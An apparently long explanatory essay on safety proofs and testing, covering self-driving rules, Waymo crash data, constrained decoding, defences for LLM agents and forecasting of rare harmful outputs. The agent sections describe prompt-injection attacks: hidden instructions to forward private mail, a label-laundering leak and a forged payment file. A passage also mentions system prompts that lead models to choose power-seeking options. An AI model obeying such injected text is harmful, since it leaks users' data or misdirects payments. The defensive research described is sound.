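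Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident" and that such cars would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of human-driven cars. The first claim holds under the model's definition of responsibility, if the sensors and brakes work as assumed. The second is a forecast of accident rates that no theorem in RSS implies.

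A blog post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, defends RSS as an example of what proofs can do in the physical world. One commenter objected that the road might be more slippery than the system estimates, and that RSS in effect assumes pedestrians follow the rules too. The post's author replied that engineers already handle slippery roads with ordinary failure analysis, and that a car can be safe even if others are able to hit it. Both are right, because RSS is a reasonable account of careful driving but doesn't guarantee that the car won't hit anyone, which is what matters most to the people at risk.

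### Who chooses the numbers?

Engineers can measure the response time ρ on the car itself, and software can enforce the limit on acceleration. The braking rate b_min depends on the tyres and the road, so it has to be lower in rain or on ice. The last parameter, b_max, describes the car in front, and the follower cannot know its value.

The table shows how the 102.75-metre gap changes when one parameter changes. The last column is the number of cars per hour that one lane can carry at 30 m/s if every car is 5 metres long and leaves exactly the minimum gap.

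| Change | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 103 m | 1,000 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 79 m | 1,280 |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,470 |
| Leader may brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m | 910 |
| Leader may stop instantly | 159 m | 660 |

Drivers at this speed commonly leave a gap of less than 45 metres, according to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which corresponds to at least 2,160 cars per hour. The original values would therefore cut the lane's capacity by more than half. Other drivers would probably also move into a 103-metre gap, and the automated car would have to drop back each time. The values in the third row solve this problem, but they require the car to brake hard whenever the gap falls below 39 metres, which it may be unable to do on a wet road.

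If b_max is too low, some real drivers will brake harder than it allows, and the proof will not cover them. A value high enough to cover everyone makes the car obstruct traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since they determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a study that calibrated RSS on recordings of everyday driving. This is a sensible way to choose b_max, but it means that the limit on the leader's braking comes from a sample of drivers.

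### Sensors bring the probabilities back

The proofs assume that the positions and speeds of other road users are known, but a real car has to estimate them. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 150 metres from a stopped car. The moving car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² if the stopped car is in its lane, but it doesn't need to brake if the stopped car is 5 metres to the side, off the road. An error of about 3% of the distance is enough to confuse the two cases. As with the image classifiers, nobody can write a condition on camera images that is true exactly when there is a car in the lane, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use sampling.

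They want fewer than one safety-critical sensing error per billion hours. An error is either a "miss", when the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, or a "ghost", when it treats a safe one as dangerous and may brake hard for nothing. Testing the whole system to that standard would take billions of hours. They propose three subsystems that use different technology, with the majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. Each subsystem has a probability of at most p per hour of a miss, and the same for a ghost. For any two of them, they assume that

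P(both miss) ≤ c·p²

and likewise for ghosts, where c = 1 would mean the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong together. There are three pairs and two kinds of error, so the total probability is at most 6·c·p². With c = 1 and p at one in 100,000 hours, that is 0.6 errors per billion hours. By the rule of three, about 300,000 error-free hours per subsystem would be enough to establish p.

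Almost all of this reduction comes from the assumption about c. Suppose heavy fog occurs in one hour in 10,000, and each subsystem misses only in fog, with a 10% chance of a miss per foggy hour. Its overall rate is still one miss in 100,000 hours, so its test results look the same. But even if the subsystems fail independently within the fog, at least two miss together in 2.8% of foggy hours. This gives 2.8 joint misses per million hours of driving, which is 2,800 times the target.

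Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give engineering reasons to expect a small c. Radar works in bad weather, but metal objects can cause errors in its readings, while rarely affecting cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. They also expect a car in fog to slow down. These reasons are plausible, but they don't measure c.

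Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined the same problem for life-critical software in 1993. They argued that testing cannot show failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, because it would take far too long. Combining separately written programs does not solve this, they argued, because it helps only if the programs fail independently, and experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. For the sensors, checking directly that joint errors are rare enough would take billions of hours, as many as testing the complete system.

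Engineers can test more effectively when they know which weaknesses the subsystems might share. In the example above, a thousand hours of testing in fog would reveal about 28 joint misses. Testing for a shared weakness that nobody has thought of, such as missing an unfamiliar vehicle, is much harder. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, raised this problem in response to the blog post. He argued that no method can be guaranteed to recognise everything new, so safety in an open world cannot be proved. His suggestion of "provable safety modulo assumptions" gave the post its amended title.

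Even the error rate of a single subsystem depends on the mix of conditions in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that is better with cats than with dogs, so it scores 94% on a test set of mostly cats and 86% on one of mostly dogs. The same problem arises when engineers test a sensor mostly in sunshine, or test it on recordings of human driving if automated cars end up in different situations.

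### The mileage argument

Testers could instead skip the components, put the whole car on the road and count crashes. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how far it would have to go. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do better, using the formula behind the rule of three, they would have to drive

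−ln(0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. A death along the way raises the requirement, to about 435 million miles after one and 578 million after two.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a rate of one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. They conclude that, at 30 mph, it would take 30 million miles of driving to show that a car matches human drivers, and 30 billion to show a rate a thousand times lower. These distances are too short for the usual 95% confidence, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of completing 30 million miles without a fatal accident. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 90 million and 90 billion miles, which strengthens their case.

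They add that any change to the planning software means starting the testing again, since the new version might have a fault that the old one didn't. In their view, simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator may predict one version's accident rate perfectly but fail to model how the next version might confuse human drivers by doing something odd. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, also regard testing alone as intractable for systems like these, and see formal verification as a way to reduce the amount of testing by ruling out large classes of errors.

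### What 271 million driverless miles have settled

The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same places.

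The third column of the table gives the number of crash-free miles, calculated from the human rate, that would have been enough to show a lower rate. The Waymo counts are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human rate as exact. The last row uses the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

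| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Death | 0.01 | 275 million | 3 | not published separately | not settled |

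Waymo has driven more than enough miles for statistically significant results in the first three rows. Chance cannot plausibly explain three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a significant result on deaths, so it cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, as indirect evidence. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A guarantee that the car will never be to blame for a crash would still permit crashes like the remaining 18%.

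Those who doubted in 2016 and 2017 that driving data could demonstrate safety were right about deaths, and even more so about the billion-hour target. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need over 400 years to drive the 90 billion miles that target requires. Injuries, however, are common enough, and the difference in injury rates between Waymo and human drivers is large enough, that a few million miles can reveal it. But those miles had to come from cars already operating on public roads without drivers, so the data could not have justified putting them there.

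The types of crash differ a good deal. These are the crashes with a reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
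| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

In Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, the reductions were 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% for intersections, so the pattern has been stable. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. Waymo includes every crash regardless of fault, so the counts cannot be used to tell which vehicle was behind. RSS can stop a car from hitting the one ahead but does little to prevent the one behind from hitting it. Nine head-on crashes involved an airbag deployment, against an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.

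The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of street, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims offers a partial check. Across 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for those in cars from 2018 to 2021.

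These are the company's own calculations, although the methods have been peer reviewed and outside researchers can download the data. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles so far, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

### New software, new cities, new habits

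Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. If every change restarted the count, none of these miles would be evidence about the cars now on the road. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool versions, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it. The record so far partly supports pooling. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million in Waymo's June 2026 update, and 95% at 271 million. All three percentages are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, which would mean none in the latest 100 million miles, though some police reports may be outstanding.

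A record of success built up over time doesn't rule out a bad update. If an update made serious crashes four times as common as Waymo's average so far, the fleet would average 2.3 of them in three months of driving, with a 10% chance of having none. Minor crashes would give an earlier warning only if they also became more common.

New cities raise a similar problem. Atlanta shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have none 15% of the time. There is more data on injuries of any kind. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the human rates differ. This suggests that Waymo's injury rate carries over to similar cities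 better than the percentage reduction does, but it is little evidence of how Waymo would perform in Minneapolis in January.

As people buy cars with better safety features, the human crash rate should fall, and Waymo's advantage may shrink without its cars getting any worse. People may also learn to take advantage of cars that always give way. The RSS proofs hold however often drivers do something, as long as it stays within the assumed limits, but those limits can go out of date. If automatic emergency braking leads more cars to stop as hard as their tyres allow, more lead cars will brake harder than b_max, the maximum RSS assumes.

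### How standards and regulators use both

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, sets failure-rate targets for hardware and prescribes how to develop and test software. It covers a brake controller that breaks down, but not a car that pulls out in front of a lorry when nothing has malfunctioned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2017 that no standard covered such driving decisions. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, partly fills this gap by listing the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must include, but it does not set their numerical values.

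Before releasing a new version, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After deployment, it uses crash statistics to check whether the safety case was right, not as proof that the cars are safe enough. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and can investigate them. Researchers have also agreed on a checklist, RAVE, for comparing such crashes with those of human drivers, and it is being developed into an international standard.

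Measuring how often a proof's assumptions fail combines the two kinds of evidence more directly. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses its formal model of RSS to derive monitors that check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes, and any counterexamples are used to revise the model. A fleet could run similar checks on real traffic and record, for example, every lead car that brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_max. Such events are far more common than deaths, so the fleet would need far fewer miles to estimate their rate.

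## Language models restricted to permitted outputs and tool calls

Large language models can have over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition, and they accept any text as input, so no verifier comes close to proving how one will answer every prompt. But a language model only produces probabilities. A surrounding program turns them into text and carries out any actions requested in the text. If that program lets through only permitted outputs, no prompt can get a forbidden output through, even one written by an attacker. This can be proved without analysing the model, as with the cap on the small network's output in the first section.

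### Masking tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model draws one token. Before each draw, grammar-constrained decoding removes the tokens that cannot lead to a valid output.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to fill in a field that may hold only "approve", "deny" or "refer", where "refer" passes the claim to a person. The program keeps track of the text so far with a finite automaton, which *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) defines as a set of states with rules for moving between them, a start state and some accepting states. It then works like this:

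1. At the start, allow only tokens that begin one of the three words, such as "app", "de" or "refer". Block the rest, such as "The" and "yes".
2. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw a token, say "de".
3. The text can now only become "deny", so allow "n" and "ny" and block everything else.
4. Once the text is "deny", allow only the marker that ends the output.

The mask blocks a token only if no valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token, so it is maximally permissive in the same sense as a shield. Program code and other formats with nested brackets need a grammar and a parser instead of a finite automaton, but the decoding loop is the same.

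*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) gives the exact guarantee that any completed output belongs to the language the grammar defines, provided the masking program is exact. Nothing guarantees that the model will complete its output. With a limit of one token, the insurer's field might hold only "de". A limit of eight tokens fixes this, because eight are always enough for seven letters and an end marker. No limit guarantees that a free-text field will be completed, since the model may never close the quotation marks.

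Restricting a model to exactly the permitted outputs also takes some care. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) explains that a model's tokens often don't line up with the symbols of a formal language, so one token may contain a bracket and part of the name that follows it. A program that blocks only the tokens that cause an immediate error can reach a point where every token would cause one. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the program must then backtrack.

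The grammar can also be wrong. If the insurer's grammar allowed any text after the first word, "approve only if the receipts arrive" would be valid, and software that read only the first word would pay the claim.

Masking can be fast, even though the program may have to check over 100,000 tokens at every step. Engines such as the one in *XGrammar* (2024) are built to find the invalid tokens quickly. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that its method adds little or no overhead, and in many cases produces output faster than without a mask, because the method does much of the work in advance and predicts several tokens ahead. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), this speed depends on having the grammar beforehand.

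### How a mask changes the answers

Suppose the model's first token is "de" with probability 60%, "refer" with 30% and "approve" with 10%. After "de", it continues with "fer" 95% of the time and "ny" 5% of the time. Its most likely answer is therefore "defer", which the field doesn't allow.

| Output | Model alone | Valid outputs only, rescaled | With the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| defer | 57% | – | – |
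| deny | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| refer | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| approve | 10% | 23% | 10% |

The mask allows "de" because "deny" begins that way, and by the next step "deny" is the only permitted word left. As a result, claims that the model would have postponed are denied. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a model assigns equal probability to 17 valid strings but masking produces one of them half the time.

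The simplest correction is to let the model answer freely and discard invalid answers until a valid one appears. This gives exactly the third column and takes 2.3 attempts on average here, but there is no limit on how many it might take. With only three words, the program could also calculate the probability of each and choose among them according to those probabilities. Longer formats have too many valid outputs for that, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical. *GrammarRL* trains the model with the mask in place so that it learns to work within the mask. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead changes the decoding, aiming to keep the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs the same as in the original model.

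Masking can raise or lower accuracy. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* finds that accuracy can drop significantly when the mask forces the model to split text into unusual tokens. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that a constraint that fits the target language helps a small model more than a large one, presumably because the small model makes more mistakes of form. These results are averages over particular models and tasks, but masking guarantees the form of the output whether accuracy rises or falls.

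### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Constrained decoding can also make a model's tool calls well formed. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as one that sends an email, and a well-formed call can still send the wrong email. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails for a manager. One of the emails contains text telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward a private message to a stranger. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because the model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text.

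CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the two. It builds on an idea of the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed using two models. The privileged model reads the user's request but none of the data, and the quarantined model reads the data but cannot call tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A plan to tell Bob about a meeting might have three steps:

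1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to delete its files, the agent won't, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote the plan never reads the message. The attacker could still post a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from an untrusted channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks step 3. Each policy is a Python function that takes the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

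A value computed from several others inherits all of their restrictions. For instance, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The main guarantee, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls always follow a plan determined by trusted information alone. Untrusted data can still control which branch of the plan the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates this on agents that operate a computer screen, where a fake button can make the agent take a dangerous branch of its own plan.

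### Where the labels get lost

CaMeL has no theorem showing that its labels catch every forbidden flow, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that they don't. One of their examples works roughly like this:

1. Set two variables, "rich" and "temp", to true.
2. If the secret bank balance is above a threshold, set "temp" to false.
3. If "temp" is true, set "rich" to false.
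4. If "rich" is true, email the attacker.

When the balance is high, "temp" becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the assignment in step 3, so "rich" stays true without getting the label, and CaMeL allows the email. When the balance is low, no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is high or low. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make it count as trusted.

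They designed a small programming language for agents that closes these gaps. Using the proof checker Lean, they proved that it satisfies noninterference, which means roughly that secret data cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider observes. The theorem does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. It is stated in terms of probabilities because language models are random, but it holds whatever those probabilities are, so nobody has to estimate them.

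Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent did not obey it, but included the database text in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. The system was hijacked even though each agent followed its own plan. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

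### Proofs and benchmark scores

Other recent designs run their checks before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT turns the plan into a state diagram and checks every path through it. This allows rules about the whole plan, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or escalated", which CaMeL's checks on single calls cannot express. CaMeLoT treats the number of times a loop repeats as a nondeterministic choice. Its proofs therefore hold for any number of repetitions, but it may reject some safe plans. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for a benchmark. The other six depend on facts unknown until the plan runs, such as who can open a shared file.

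*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, in which the agent writes its actions as code in the programming language Scala. Secret data arrives in a sealed container, and the compiler rejects any code that could pass the contents to a file or the network. The guarantee does not cover wrong answers, leaks through timing, or what outside programs do after the agent starts them.

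The table lists these guarantees beside the test results. Arrows point from results without the protection to results with it. FIDES is Costa and colleagues' system, and Randori is an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their own programming language.

| System and model | What holds for every input | Basis | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL in each agent, five models | Each agent's plan depends only on its instructions | Design | 21.6 points fewer | 12.9% → 0.2% |
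| Multi-CaMeL, five models | The whole system's plan depends only on trusted text | Informal proof | 24.8 points fewer | 12.9% → 0.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Secrets do not flow directly to forbidden places | Written proof | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | Secrets do not reach the agent's output | Compiler's type checks | 88% → 90% | 11 → 0 (131 trials) |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | Noninterference, apart from approved exceptions | Machine-checked proof | 75% | 2 (432 trials) |

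The last two columns are averages for particular models, tasks and attacks, so they can't be compared across rows. Most come from versions of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The losses for the two CaMeL systems come from a different benchmark and were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 14.3 points. Costa and colleagues left out attacks that they judged harmless or wrongly scored. Before these exclusions, the automatic scoring had counted 160 attacks without protection and 3 with FIDES.

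No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in 949 attempts per model, which puts the success rate for attacks like those in the benchmark below about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But no attack succeeded in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5 without protection either. The benchmark results therefore do not distinguish the two systems, although only multi-CaMeL has an argument that covers untried attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into the unprotected score, since more determined attackers have broken every frontier model in a large test. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a similar result on the Slack tasks. Its agent and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies switched off, so the test could not measure how much protection the policies added.

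A harder test assumes that the attacker already controls the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run for 609 combinations of task and attack, and 18 attacks got past the enforcement. Four succeeded because the policy left out a dangerous combination of tools. This kind of testing seems to me the most useful complement to a proof, because it can reveal mistakes in the specification, which the proof assumes is correct.

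### How much to forbid

Strict rules also block legitimate tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, both systems blocked 17 of them. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and turning on the policies reduced completed tasks from 32 of 48 to 18. Successful attacks fell from 1 in 240 to none in 231. The policies stopped few additional attacks because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped most of them. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack required a tool call that the plan would never contain.

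*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on the same agent. With only the benchmark's built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Under a strict policy taken from FIDES, those figures were 33.2% and 0.6%. Under a looser policy based on where data came from, they were 62.5% and 0.9%. The looser policy looks clearly better on these figures, but they don't show what else it permits. An attacker could find that out by reading the policy.

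Some of the loss in usefulness comes from labels that spread too far. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, a cautious system applies the restrictions of all ten to its answer. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced the output and removes half of the unnecessary labels, with a measured miss rate of 3.9%. Where a system relies on these estimates, its guarantee becomes statistical.

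FIDES uses constrained decoding to relax its rules without losing the proof. The quarantined model may read an untrusted email if it can answer only "yes" or "no". The email can then influence the plan by at most one bit, which is too little to carry an address or a new instruction. Ten such answers could still pick out any of 1,024 possibilities, so a designer has to count them, and even one answer can do harm if "yes" releases a payment.

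### Valid answers that are wrong

The insurer's field has the same weakness. A forged receipt can lead the model to answer "approve" even though the mask works and the guarantee holds. The insurer can strengthen the guarantee by allowing "approve" only for claims under £500 that come with a receipt, since ordinary software can check both conditions. Each condition also sends some honest claims to a person. The insurer really wants to approve only genuine claims, but nobody can write that as a rule about the output. (Stating what counts as harm is an even bigger problem for the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.) The insurer has to use sampling to estimate how often the model approves false claims.

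The agent tests show the same limit. Both successful attacks on Randori were on one task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Randori allowed the payment because its plan had approved the use of the file in advance, as the task required. With such approvals switched off, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer pay a real bill from a file. Labels record where text came from, so they cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists checking the meaning of free-form content behind a valid request as an open question for its own system.

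## Language models tested for rare harmful outputs

A model whose outputs are restricted can still give harmful answers that the rules permit, so developers also test how often it does. Suppose a developer sends the model 10,000 prompts and finds no harmful output. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If people then use the model a billion times, it could produce up to 300,000 harmful outputs without exceeding that rate. The test result is also consistent with it producing none.

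A popular model can reach a billion uses within a day. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure. The limit of 300,000 expected failures assumes that someone notices every harmful output in the test. If an automated scorer catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 375,000.

### How many tests is 10,000 prompts?

When a test finds failures, evaluators usually report an error bar based on the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of prompts. With 100 failures in 10,000 independent prompts, the rate is 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

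Prompts are often not independent. A test set might contain 100 rewordings of each of 100 requests. If rewordings of the same request tend to fail together, with correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·r

for groups of m prompts. With m = 100 and r = 0.1 this factor is 10.9, which makes the error bar 3.3 times as wide. Miller (2024), who recommended calculating errors by group for language models, reported ratios above three on some popular tests. In the extreme case, all the rewordings of a request pass or fail together. The 10,000 clean answers then amount to 100 independent tests, the limit is about 3%, and a billion uses could include 30 million failures.

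Repeated sampling raises a similar problem. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. Suppose an evaluator collects ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and all 10,000 answers are harmless. If every prompt carries the same risk, this is as informative as testing 10,000 different prompts once each. But if a few prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the repeats add nothing, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. New prompts are at least as good as repeats for estimating the average failure rate, but an evaluator needs repeats to estimate how likely each prompt is to cause a failure.

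### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Among 1,000 prompts that all produced refusals, some may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and others 1 in a trillion. They examine how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

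Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

| One prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
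| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% | forecast |

On these numbers, the evaluation would almost certainly contain no harmful output, yet the worst of a billion prompts would succeed nearly half the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

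ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = a·ψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a line like this for many distributions, but not all.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to elicit instructions for making it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against much larger samples. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because they could calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities. In a separate test, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up a chatbot for a particular job, and measured how often each led the model to choose a power-seeking or similar option in multiple-choice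 questions.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The simpler method assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Forecast | Tail method | Simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
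| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors concerned very small probabilities, where even an error that large matters little in practice. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the simpler method's in 72%.

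Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for useful instructions anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

### A rare kind of prompt

None of these forecasts spanned more than three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from 10,000 prompts to a billion uses spans five. They also assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

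The line can fail even when the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. If these prompts are of a different kind from the rest, such as a jailbreak nobody has tried yet, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and its forecast is too low. A better method of drawing the line would not help, because the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

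They also show that the usual way of fitting the line tends to make the forecast too high when the tail is straight, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. If the tail curves, the error can go in either direction.

The problem also occurs with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that had been flagged as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

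Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, then fine-tune the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without one, the forecasts improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so it cannot help with an attack that nobody has thought of.

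### Making rare failures common

A tester who has some idea where failures lie can look there and correct for having done so. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain phrase, and the model fails on half of those prompts and no others. The failure rate is then 1 in 2 million. Instead of drawing prompts as users would, the tester adjusts the mix so that half contain the phrase. Each prompt with the phrase is now 500,000 times as common as in normal use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/500,000. If 250 of 1,000 prompts fail, the estimate is

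250 × (1/500,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 2 million

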